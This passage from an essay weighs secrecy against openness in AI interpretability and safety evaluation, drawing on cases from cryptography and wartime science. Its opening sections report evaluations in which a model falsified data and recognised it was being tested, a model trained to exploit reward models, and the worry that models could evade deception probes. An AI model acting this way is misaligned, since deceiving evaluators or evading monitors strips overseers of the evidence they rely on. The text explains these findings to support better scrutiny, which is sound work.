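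Apollo Research, another evaluator, did look for deception in GPT-6 Astra. It had three days with a near-final version and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, however, Astra mentioned being in a test in half of the samples, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI published that conclusion in its system card, which suggests that an outside evaluator can get an unwelcome caveat to readers.

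Limited access also restricted what Apollo could find. It could not see Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. Internal readings like Anthropic's might have shown whether Astra also recognized the tests without mentioning them, but Apollo would have needed access to the model's activity.

#### Planted flaws

Blind tests can help estimate the number missing from the illustration, the share of unsafe models that would pass. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim. The aim was to exploit systematic mistakes made by reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues then gave the model to four teams who didn't know the aim.

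Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their techniques included SAEs, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning of the model. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the aim. The result supports Casper's argument, though it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more.

Three successes in three attempts provide little evidence about the true detection rate. If teams with full access found such flaws only 37 percent of the time, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. A flaw that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because the training used to plant it may leave clear traces. Anthropic has since run automated versions of such tests. AI agents that could read descriptions of a model's activity did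 better than agents that could not, sometimes without seeing the training data.

Blind tests would be more useful to the public if an outsider planted the flaws. A company that designs the test, chooses the tools and reports the score could discard the tests its tools failed. An outside body could give a company ten models, some with flaws and some without, and publish how many the company's tools classified correctly. The company wouldn't have to reveal its tools. The score would show how well its methods worked in general, but would not prove that they had worked on a particular new model.

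#### Reviewers and embedded evaluators

Outsiders can also review the argument without running experiments. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote about its summer 2025 models, and agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. A reviewer who sees the passages a company removed from the public version can judge whether they support the conclusion. But if the company ran an analysis and left it out of the report altogether, the reviewer may not know to ask about it.

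Readers can review the public version and sometimes reach a mixed verdict. After reading the Opus 4.6 card, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had been right to release the model, but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5. This kind of criticism is possible only because Anthropic publishes its reasoning at length.

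In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. An evaluator present while a team runs its analyses could count the attempts, see which ones the team drops, and ask for a different layer or a stronger intervention. This would address selective reporting better than reviewing the finished document.

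How well outside evaluation works depends on terms that are easy to overlook. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish can't warn the public about a dispute, and an evaluator who depends on the company for income or future access may hesitate to challenge it. Evaluators who spend months working alongside a team may also come to share its assumptions.

As of early October, there is little to judge, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a report by an embedded evaluator. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's first release since the call to slow down. The announcement names METR and a firm called Frontier Design as external evaluators but doesn't call either of them embedded, and METR had access through an API for a fixed period.

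#### Deciding on the analysis in advance

A company could also limit its freedom to choose which results to report. Before examining a model, it would write down which features or probes it will use, on which layer and version of the model, and what reading would count as a failure. It would then report every result. In the illustration, the reader would see either a single test with a 5 percent chance or all five tests with their results.

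The company can commit to a plan without revealing it early by publishing a hash, a short string that a program computes from the plan's text and that changes completely if anyone alters a word. When the company later releases the plan, or shows it to an auditor, anyone with the text can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed. The hash can't show whether the company had already run the analysis in private, so someone would also have to confirm when the model became available for testing.

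Anthropic's researchers began monitoring Mythos Preview with a list of concepts they had chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and test awareness, and later added features they had noticed while reading transcripts. Adding features during an investigation makes sense because nobody can list every problem beforehand. But findings from the original list and findings from later additions deserve different weight, so readers would need to know which is which. Jacopin made this distinction clear in his rhyme study by reporting both the result from the measure he had chosen in advance and the recount that reversed it. No leading developer appears to have published a complete advance plan for the interpretability part of a safety assessment.

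### What the law requires

Current laws require companies to disclose some of their conclusions but much less of the evidence behind them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may remove trade secrets and details whose publication would threaten security, but they must explain the removals as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

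The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the evaluations. The European Commission can demand the documents and request access to the model itself, through an API or other technical means. Officials have to protect trade secrets, so this is closer to the FDA's review of confidential evidence than to publication, but developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

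Neither law requires a developer to study its model's internals or to report how many analyses it tried before finding the one it cites. In California, a company that left out four failed analyses might be making a misleading statement. But the attorney general, who enforces the act, would first have to learn that the analyses existed, most likely from an employee. The act protects employees from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger.

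## What secrecy did to cryptography

When a company cites private evidence about its models, the public has to trust work it can't inspect. Cryptographers have argued about this kind of trust for more than a century, and enough secret projects have become known to outsiders to compare how they turned out.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. One was that an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened the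 principle to "the enemy knows the system".

An army can replace a lost key, but if it relies on a secret method, it may have to replace all its equipment after the enemy captures one machine. Petitcolas extends the point to security in general, arguing that any secret is a possible source of failure, so people should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

As Petitcolas notes on his website, the principle only requires designers to work as though the method were public, not to publish it. The case for publishing rests on how people judge a cipher's strength. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no fast attack. Designers know how long it would take to try every key, and that they haven't found a shortcut themselves. It is much better evidence if many skilled strangers, who would make their names by finding one, have also failed.

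Publication only gives strangers the opportunity. A published cipher that nobody has tried to break is no better tested than a secret one.

### Secret designs that outsiders broke

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls and data while leaving investigators a way to listen. A chip would decrypt a conversation only after receiving a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the sending chip's serial number, a copy of the conversation's key that only the government could unlock, and a 16-bit checksum. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the cipher and kept it secret, though a small panel of civilian experts reviewed it.

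Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wanted to know what stopped people from sending a fake field. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that very little did. The receiving chip could not check the serial number or the locked key, so it relied on the checksum. A random string would therefore pass with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2^{16}} = \frac{1}{65{,}536}$$

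A user could test random strings on their own chip until one passed, then send that string. The recipient's chip would accept it, and an investigator who unlocked the string would find only random numbers.

The government's reply, NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, quoted Blaze's draft estimate that the search took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call. It pointed out that the flaw affected only the wiretapping feature and did not expose anyone's messages. It also said government researchers had known a determined user could defeat the feature and had accepted this. If so, the public had been debating the proposal without knowing about a weakness that its designers knew about.

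Clipper is a weaker argument for publishing designs than it seems, because Blaze never saw the secret parts of the design. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA gave him a card containing a related chip and agreed to let him publish. He did all his experiments through the card's ordinary interface. He thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because the government would have had to protect an enormous database of keys and the chip made cheap encryption expensive.

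GSM, the digital mobile phone standard of the 1990s, is a clearer case. Many operators used a secret algorithm called COMP128 to check that a SIM card was genuine. After a partial description leaked, Marc Briceno, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner worked out the rest. In April 1998 they announced that they could extract a card's secret key by sending the card about 150,000 chosen queries. Someone who had the card for several hours could clone it.

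A5/1 and A5/2, the secret ciphers that protected GSM calls, also turned out to be weak. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, cite them as precedents for their work on TETRA, a radio standard that police, armed forces and emergency services use around the world. Operators of pipelines, railways and power grids use it too. ETSI, the European standards body responsible for TETRA, published most of the specification but showed the encryption algorithms only to approved parties who signed non-disclosure agreements. Meijer and colleagues bought a Motorola radio, broke its protections and extracted the algorithms.

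One of them, TEA1, compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits. This reduces the number of possible keys from 2⁸⁰ to 2³², or about four billion, which a standard laptop can search in under a minute. Meijer and colleagues concluded that the weakening was deliberate. In Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the responsible committee, rejected the word "backdoor" but agreed that the designers had weakened TEA1 to satisfy export rules.

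An ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that manufacturers had known about the shorter key and could have advised their customers. Meijer and colleagues think the non-disclosure agreements kept customers uninformed while hostile governments probably had the specification. So for about 25 years, people at several companies could read the design while the public still believed the key had 80 bits. This is a problem for any closed research community, including the one Nate Soares wanted for interpretability, because experts don't protect the public if they can't tell it what they find.

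Murgatroyd's best defence was that, apart from TEA1's short key, the flaws were in the protocol, which had always been public. Meijer and colleagues agree that outsiders could have found one of the most severe flaws without knowing the secret algorithms. That flaw let an attacker send a radio a false time signal to make it reuse the stream of bits that encrypts its messages. They speculate that the secrecy around the ciphers discouraged people from studying TETRA at all.

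The researchers found no serious weakness in TEA2 and TEA3, which ETSI had kept secret under similar agreements. An oddity in TEA3 worried them, but Gregor Leander, a cryptographer in Bochum who examined it for Zetter, saw no way to exploit it. A customer in 2020 could not tell these two ciphers from TEA1.

ETSI initially kept its replacement algorithms secret too because, according to Murgatroyd, governments strongly recommended it. In November 2023 it announced that it would release all the algorithms and welcomed independent academic reviews (ETSI, 2023). Cryptographers have since begun those reviews, starting with TEA3 in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

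### Secret work that was years ahead

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The algorithm was public, but the reasons for its design were not. It relied on eight lookup tables called S-boxes, and many people suspected that their unexplained entries concealed a trapdoor.

Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack, which they described in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attacker encrypts two messages, $m$ and $m'$, that differ in a known way. DES mixes in part of the key $k$ with the operation ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. The key then drops out of the difference between the two results:

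$$(m \oplus k) \oplus (m' \oplus k) = m \oplus m'$$

The S-boxes change this difference, but some changes are more likely than others. An attacker who follows the likely ones through the cipher's rounds can work back to the key. Biham and Shamir's first version of the attack was faster than an exhaustive search on DES with up to 15 rounds, but not on the full 16.

DES narrowly withstood differential cryptanalysis because IBM already knew about the attack. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that his team at IBM had understood the method by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. One of their rules was that when two inputs to an S-box differ in a given way, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs may produce the same output difference. As a result, even an improved attack on the full cipher needs the target's machine to encrypt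 over a hundred trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

IBM kept the design criteria for the DES S-boxes secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and would have reduced an American advantage. Don Coppersmith, who gave this account, helped design DES and had an interest in defending it. But anyone can check that the published S-boxes have the properties he listed, and researchers had worked out several of them before he published the list.

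IBM's reasoning stayed secret for about 16 years. Meanwhile, the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, and cryptographers used related ideas to break a four-round version in 1988 and an eight-round version in 1990. FEAL's designers might have avoided these weaknesses if IBM had published its reasoning.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was further ahead still in public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis recalls proving in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the one that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman made famous as RSA in 1977. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a scheme in which two people agree on public numbers $x$ and $q$, choose secret numbers $a$ and $b$, and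 exchange $x^a$ and $x^b$, keeping only the remainders after division by $q$. Each then raises what they received to their own secret power, and both arrive at the same key:

$$(x^b)^a = (x^a)^b = x^{ab} \pmod q$$

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their scheme in November 1976. GCHQ, which had developed the same scheme, did not disclose its work until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

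Ellis defended the secrecy. He wrote that scientists usually publish because their work gains value as it spreads, but that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it. He thought professionals in closed communities had enough contact with one another to keep the quality high. His own experience supports the point about quality, since three people at one agency found the main ideas first.

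Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British never thought of digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, and did not see their invention as a way to manage keys. Ellis's account contradicts the second claim, because he says the story began with the armed forces' trouble handling keys. He doesn't mention signatures, but he left out specific applications on purpose. The internet's security protocols grew out of the public rediscovery, so ordinary users gained nothing from GCHQ's lead for more than twenty years, whatever GCHQ itself gained.

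### Public scrutiny that came late or changed little

Open scrutiny can miss a fatal flaw for a long time. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed a way to agree on keys that they hoped would resist quantum computers. On 5 July 2022 a version called SIKE reached the fourth round of an open competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it before the end of that month.

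Castryck and Decru's attack, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, took about an hour on a single processor core against the smallest version of SIKE in the competition. It also solved a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in less than five minutes according to Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*. The two parties in SIKE publish some extra points on a curve so that each can finish the other's calculation. The attack combined those points with a theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani that had been in print since the 1990s. Castryck and Decru note that researchers had already broken some unbalanced variants of the scheme.

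Eleven years of public attention had not revealed the flaw, perhaps because few people who knew the theorem had looked at the cipher. The competition did expose it before NIST adopted SIKE as a standard. Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, told The Hacker News (2022) that the attack "breaks SIKE", and named related schemes that it also broke and others that it apparently did not.

In another case the public critics were early, and the standard stayed in place. Dual EC DRBG was a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. The NSA promoted it, and NIST published it as a standard in 2006. It used two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, with no explanation of where they came from. At a conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed why this mattered. The generator keeps a secret number $s$, derives its output from $sQ$ and derives its next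 secret number from $sP$. If whoever chose the points knew a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$, they could compute

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

and predict everything the generator produced next. They would need only a short stretch of output, plus some guesswork to recover the few bits that the generator discards.

Shumow and Ferguson could not show that anyone knew $d$, and NIST left the standard in place. RSA Security made the generator the default in a widely used software library. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The following April, NIST told users to stop using the generator.

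DES and Dual EC DRBG were both published American standards with unexplained constants and NSA involvement, and both attracted suspicion. The constants in DES made it stronger, while those in Dual EC DRBG apparently gave the NSA a backdoor. Secret groups can do excellent work, but outsiders had no reliable way to tell whether the constants strengthened or weakened a standard until someone disclosed more.

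### How much of this applies to interpretability

Coppersmith, Ellis and Blaze were writing about ciphers, so applying their experience to interpretability is an extrapolation. The difficulty of judging a secret group seems to carry over most directly. An AI company's interpretability team may be years ahead of everyone else, as IBM's cryptographers were, or may be relying on a method that doesn't work, and a short passage in a system card could read the same in both cases. A team's published papers help readers judge its competence, but they are weaker evidence of its candour, since TEA1's designers were competent too.

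Failed attempts at refutation are weaker evidence for an interpretability claim than for a cipher's security, because a successful attack on a cipher is unmistakable. Anyone could run Castryck and Decru's code and recover the secret key. A wrong or partial explanation of a model may keep producing results that look right, as happened with causal tracing and with the two accounts of the group networks. An interpretability claim may therefore survive five years of open discussion only because it is hard to refute.

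This makes outside scrutiny more necessary but less conclusive. Researchers could narrow the gap with tests that have clear answers, such as guaranteeing accuracy for tiny networks or finding flaws planted in models. Neither yet matches the test a cipher faces, in which an attacker either recovers the key or doesn't.

Another difference favours caution. Publishing a sound cipher gives an attacker little, because its security lies in the key. An insight into how models work has no equivalent secret to withhold, so anyone who learns it can use it, as with differential cryptanalysis. But publishing differential cryptanalysis also helped defenders, because cipher designers who read about it could choose better S-boxes. If an interpretability paper helps someone build a more capable model, no equivalent repair is available to everyone else.

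Kerckhoffs's advice is perhaps most useful for safety monitors. A developer could assume that everyone, including the model, knows how its probes work, and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as their training examples. But an attacker who learns one 80-bit key learns nothing about the next, whereas two probes for deception probably rely on much the same signals, so a model that learned to evade one might evade the other. Among other questions, Nanda wanted researchers to study whether retraining a probe restores its value.

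Secrecy about a closed model may also last longer than secrecy about a cipher. Meijer and colleagues argue that an algorithm shipped in millions of radios cannot stay confidential indefinitely. Claude's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so a customer has nothing to take apart. Short of a leak or a theft, outsiders will learn about its internals only if Anthropic lets them, as the NSA let Blaze experiment on its card. Even access like his would not be enough to test most claims about a model's internals, because he was testing what the chip would accept, not how it worked inside.

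General ideas are harder to keep secret than findings about a particular system. Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA caught up with GCHQ on public-key cryptography within about four years, when very few people outside government worked on cryptography. Hundreds of people now do interpretability research, often on the same open models, so separate groups are likely to reach the same method, as they did with sparse autoencoders. A company that withholds a general method can probably expect a shorter lead than IBM had, but it could keep what it learns about its own model private for as long as it keeps the weights private.

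## What secrecy did to weapons science and wartime invention

Weapons scientists could rarely test their work as decisively as cryptographers can. They often had to rely on a measurement alone, and a faulty measurement can look sound for years. Historians have reconstructed several such secret projects, and economists have measured how research changed when governments or companies restricted access to it.

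### The graphite measurement

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Early reactors needed a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two main candidates in 1940 were heavy water, which was scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to keep nuclear fission research from Nazi Germany. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, he nearly organised a pact to hold back papers in the spring of 1939. American laboratories agreed, and leading British physicists promised support. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris declined, partly because they doubted that everyone would comply, and in April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany responded by alerting their governments, and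 official research programmes followed.

A year later Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper but complied after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia University, also asked for secrecy. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed the sensitive ones to a few researchers and kept them out of print, without any government official taking part.

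In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg. They placed a source of neutrons inside a sphere of Siemens graphite and measured how far the neutrons spread. A material's tendency to absorb neutrons, its absorption cross section, follows from

$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $L$ describes how far the neutrons spread, $N$ is the number of atoms in a given volume, and $\sigma_s$ is the cross section for scattering, in which neutrons bounce off atoms. Bothe and Jensen got 9.2 millibarns (mb), the unit physicists use for these small quantities. To find out how much of this came from impurities, they burned some graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for 1.7 mb. That left 7.5 mb for the carbon itself, very close to the 7.8 mb that a colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly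 usable.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) identifies two errors in Bothe's measurement. He used a scattering value of 4 barns instead of about 4.9, and correcting this lowers his absorption cross-section from 9.2 mb to 7.7 mb. He also assumed that any boron in the graphite, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, would stay in the ash, but much of it escapes as gas when graphite burns. Pure carbon's absorption cross-section is only about 3.2 mb, so impurities caused more than half of the corrected value.

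The Germans turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. In 1976 Weart wrote that publishing the Columbia value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, also encouraged the idea that Bothe's mistake was decisive. In 1967 he attributed the mistake to air trapped between the graphite blocks. Park and colleagues rule this out, since even 1 percent air would have more than doubled the absorption.

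Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, rejects the whole story. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found boron and cadmium in the Siemens graphite and reported this to Army Ordnance, which ran the project. Walker argues that the army took Hanle's correction fully into account and chose heavy water because pure graphite seemed too expensive. In his view, Bothe became a scapegoat after the war.

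Park and colleagues support Walker with a simulation of Bothe's experiment. When they added the impurities that Hanle had reported, the result came within 1 percent of Bothe's corrected figure. They attribute the American success mainly to an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, the raw material for the graphite in the first reactor. Germany had no comparable supply, and its steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the boron but called purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

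This makes Weart's suggestion less likely but doesn't disprove it. Hanle reported the boron in April 1941, a year after the Columbia measurement, and the Germans had spent that year on other options. If the Americans had published their value, the Germans would have known early in 1940 that carbon was worth the trouble, and they might have looked harder for a clean source. But Fermi and Anderson's value of 3.0 mb was less reliable than it seemed, probably because of errors in their method. When American physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 mb.

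People also disagree about what the Germans were trying to build. Walker calls the project a weapons programme, while Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, argues that the scientists wanted to generate electricity. If Bethe is right, a working graphite reactor would have been a less immediate danger.

The secrecy about graphite is the best historical case for withholding research. A few physicists withheld their measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and Germany, without that figure, gave up on graphite as a reactor moderator, though it was cheaper than heavy water. The failed 1939 pact to withhold fission results strengthens the case, because publication did set off rival programmes.

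Bothe's error is also a strong case for openness, because secrecy inside Germany helped keep it from being corrected. Army Ordnance circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly. Meanwhile, in New York, Fermi had burned some graphite and found less than half the absorption he expected from its boron. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping with the smoke, but a physicist at the company that supplied some of the graphite dismissed the idea for much the same reason Bothe had. Hanle and Szilard both had the right explanation, but they were on opposite sides of the war and could not compare results.

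Both arguments assume that readers can use a published measurement to correct their mistakes. Withholding it made sense in 1940 because Szilard worried that Hitler's army would read it. An interpretability result has many more readers, including safety researchers at other companies, and nobody wants those researchers to keep making mistakes. Breit's system also suited a small field where most authors knew one another, and he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates.

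Openness didn't prevent every error. Fermi, Heisenberg and Bothe all relied on a 1935 scattering value from Columbia, although physicists at Cambridge had published a more accurate one and anyone could have compared the two.

### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to build a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which supporters hoped could shoot down Soviet missiles. Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, promoted the idea in letters to senior officials. In December 1983 he told the president's science adviser that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the project was ready for engineering.

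Roy Woodruff, who managed Livermore's nuclear design work, thought this was too optimistic and drafted a correction. The director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, so he didn't. A year later Teller told the chief arms negotiator, Paul Nitze, that one laser the size of an executive desk could potentially destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force. The laboratory had never tried this new design in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another letter, which called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely", and again did not send it.

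*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by the US Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, is the main official account, and it is less favourable to Woodruff than the unsent letters suggest. Three weeks after Teller's first letter, Woodruff wrote that two of the three measured properties were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Other Livermore managers had made claims much like Teller's. Woodruff briefed both the science adviser and Nitze in person. The officials who received Teller's views told another investigator that they did not feel misled.

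However, GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard and did not try to determine whether anyone's claims were correct. The Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed. GAO refused a congressman's request to retract the report, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

Cleared scientists did catch one error fairly quickly. The instruments measured the laser's brightness by the light from reflectors in its path, but the explosion could also make the reflectors glow. In April 1985 Lowell Wood, Teller's colleague, briefed the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) on results that Livermore later found to be wrong. Livermore presented revised data that July. Woodruff gave his views to most of those who had received copies of Wood's briefing, but could not arrange a meeting with the CIA director.

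The public learned much less. Newspapers reported a flaw in the instruments in November 1985. GAO answered in *SDI Program* (1986) that there was no "design flaw" but that it could not explain why in an unclassified document, so readers could not check the claim. The programme ended when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but its technical results remained secret. In Discover's *X-Ray Dreams*, the programme's last manager says only that the tests produced a robust X-ray beam.

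### Remote viewing

From the early 1970s until 1995, the US government spent about $20 million on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe distant places by psychic means. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute ran the early experiments, and the military later employed its own viewers.

Some of the early work on remote viewing was public. In 1974 Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff reported in *Nature* that judges could match a viewer's descriptions to the places a colleague had visited. Two psychologists in New Zealand, David Marks and Richard Kammann, obtained some of the transcripts and reported in *Nature* in 1978 that they contained clues, such as references to earlier sessions, that could help a judge put them in the right order. Targ and Puthoff's defenders disputed this, but they did so where other scientists could follow the argument.

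Much of the later research was classified, and the programme continued for another 17 years. In 1995 the CIA commissioned an outside evaluation from the American Institutes for Research, which asked two people with opposing views to examine the best recent experiments. Jessica Utts, a statistician, thought the experiments established a psychic effect by the standards of any other science. Ray Hyman, a psychologist and long-standing sceptic, agreed that chance could not explain the scores but suspected flaws in the method. The programme's director, for example, had judged the matches himself. Hyman also thought that secrecy had deprived the researchers of criticism from their peers.

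The institute concluded that the laboratory results did not show a psychic cause and that the viewers' reports were too vague to be useful. No report had guided an intelligence operation. The CIA then ended the programme.

Secrecy probably helped the US government's remote-viewing programme last, since officials could renew its funding without public criticism of the experiments. Secrecy doesn't explain the scientific disagreement, because parapsychologists who publish openly have argued with sceptics for more than a century. Utts and Hyman reached different conclusions from the same material.

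### How secret laboratories check their work

The United States founded Livermore in 1952 partly as a rival to Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. A rival laboratory can test claims with its own experts and experiments. In 1984 Los Alamos used a different method to measure an X-ray laser during one of its own tests, and saw little sign that the laser worked. Los Alamos physicists also helped expose the problem with Livermore's reflectors. Even so, GAO found that none of the critics named in the newspaper reports doubted that the laser had worked to some degree.

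The government also consults outside panels with security clearances, such as JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists whose members were among the laser's reviewers. GAO noted that the laser's supposed critics were programme participants or peer reviewers who supported the research while pointing out its problems. Reviewers like these can give frank technical advice, but a panel of supporters is less likely to ask whether the project should exist. The remote-viewing programme also had a committee of outside scientists in its later years, and it continued until the CIA asked people with no stake in it to review it.

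Some laboratories have secret journals. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Energy and Technology Review*, a monthly magazine about unclassified research, mentions a companion journal for weapons research and other classified programmes. Such a journal lets scientists get credit for work they can't publish elsewhere and exposes that work to colleagues on other projects. Nate Soares's closed interpretability community would need something similar.

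These arrangements depend on both laboratories answering to the same authority. The US government owned Livermore and Los Alamos, so it could pay one to check the other's work and give the reviewers the necessary clearances. Competing AI companies have no common owner that could tell one to test another's models.

In the laser case, Livermore and its reviewers found the faulty data within months, faster than outsiders corrected some published interpretability claims. Getting the correction to everyone who had heard the original claim was harder and depended on one manager's access to senior officials.

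### Studies of restricted knowledge

Individual cases can't show how much research is lost to secrecy, because nobody sees the work that other people would have done without it. Economists have tried to estimate the loss by comparing researchers or inventions affected by a change in access to knowledge with similar ones that weren't.

During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications. An order halted examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention. The government lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended. Daniel Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, found that the orders held back the inventions' commercial use and that inventors built on them less and later. The orders also appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

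Officials chose inventions for their military value, so the secret ones may have differed from the rest in ways a comparison can't fully adjust for. Some wartime technology would have become less important in peacetime even without secrecy. The secrecy orders also prevented inventors from selling their ideas freely, so the study's results reflect more than the effect of not publishing.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the break in scientific contact that began in 1914, when the war cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. The Allies then boycotted German and Austrian scientists for several years. The economists compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best recent work from abroad with those whose fields had relied on work from home. The first group published less in leading journals, produced less work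 that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

When scientists lost access to papers, those who had relied on the top 1 percent of research lost twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. But scientists also lost colleagues, money and time to the war, so this comparison isolates the effect of losing papers only if those other losses affected both groups about equally.

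A third study, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), concerns research tools. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont held rights over two kinds of genetically engineered mice, and its licences put conditions on how academics could use and share them. DuPont relaxed these conditions in agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999. The study compared citations to the papers that had introduced the mice, before and after the agreements, with citations to papers on mice that the agreements didn't cover. The same before-and-after comparison could show whether Gemma Scope increased research on Gemma 2.

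Research that built on the newly available mice increased. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not used the mice before, and it included new lines of research. The study can't show whether the additional papers were correct, since a citation means only that someone used or mentioned a paper.

The only randomised evidence comes from a field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), reported in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*. In a two-week programming contest, 733 participants tried to solve a computational biology problem. Some could see and reuse other people's solutions during the contest, while others saw them only at the end. With early disclosure, fewer people took part actively and they made less effort, but the solutions were better because participants improved the best approach available. They also tried fewer different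 approaches.

This differs from the mouse study, in which openness increased variety, probably because people shared different kinds of things. A mouse is a tool for studying many diseases, whereas the contest entries were all answers to one fixed question. Once a good answer is visible, starting again from a different idea becomes risky.

### Quantity, quality and private AI laboratories

The studies of patents and mice measure how much research followed and where it went. The study of the First World War includes measures of importance, such as Nobel nominations, and the contest measured quality directly because a computer scored every solution. None of them measured how many false claims survived. The evidence that secrecy protects errors comes from the cases of graphite, the X-ray laser and remote viewing, which people remember largely because something went wrong.

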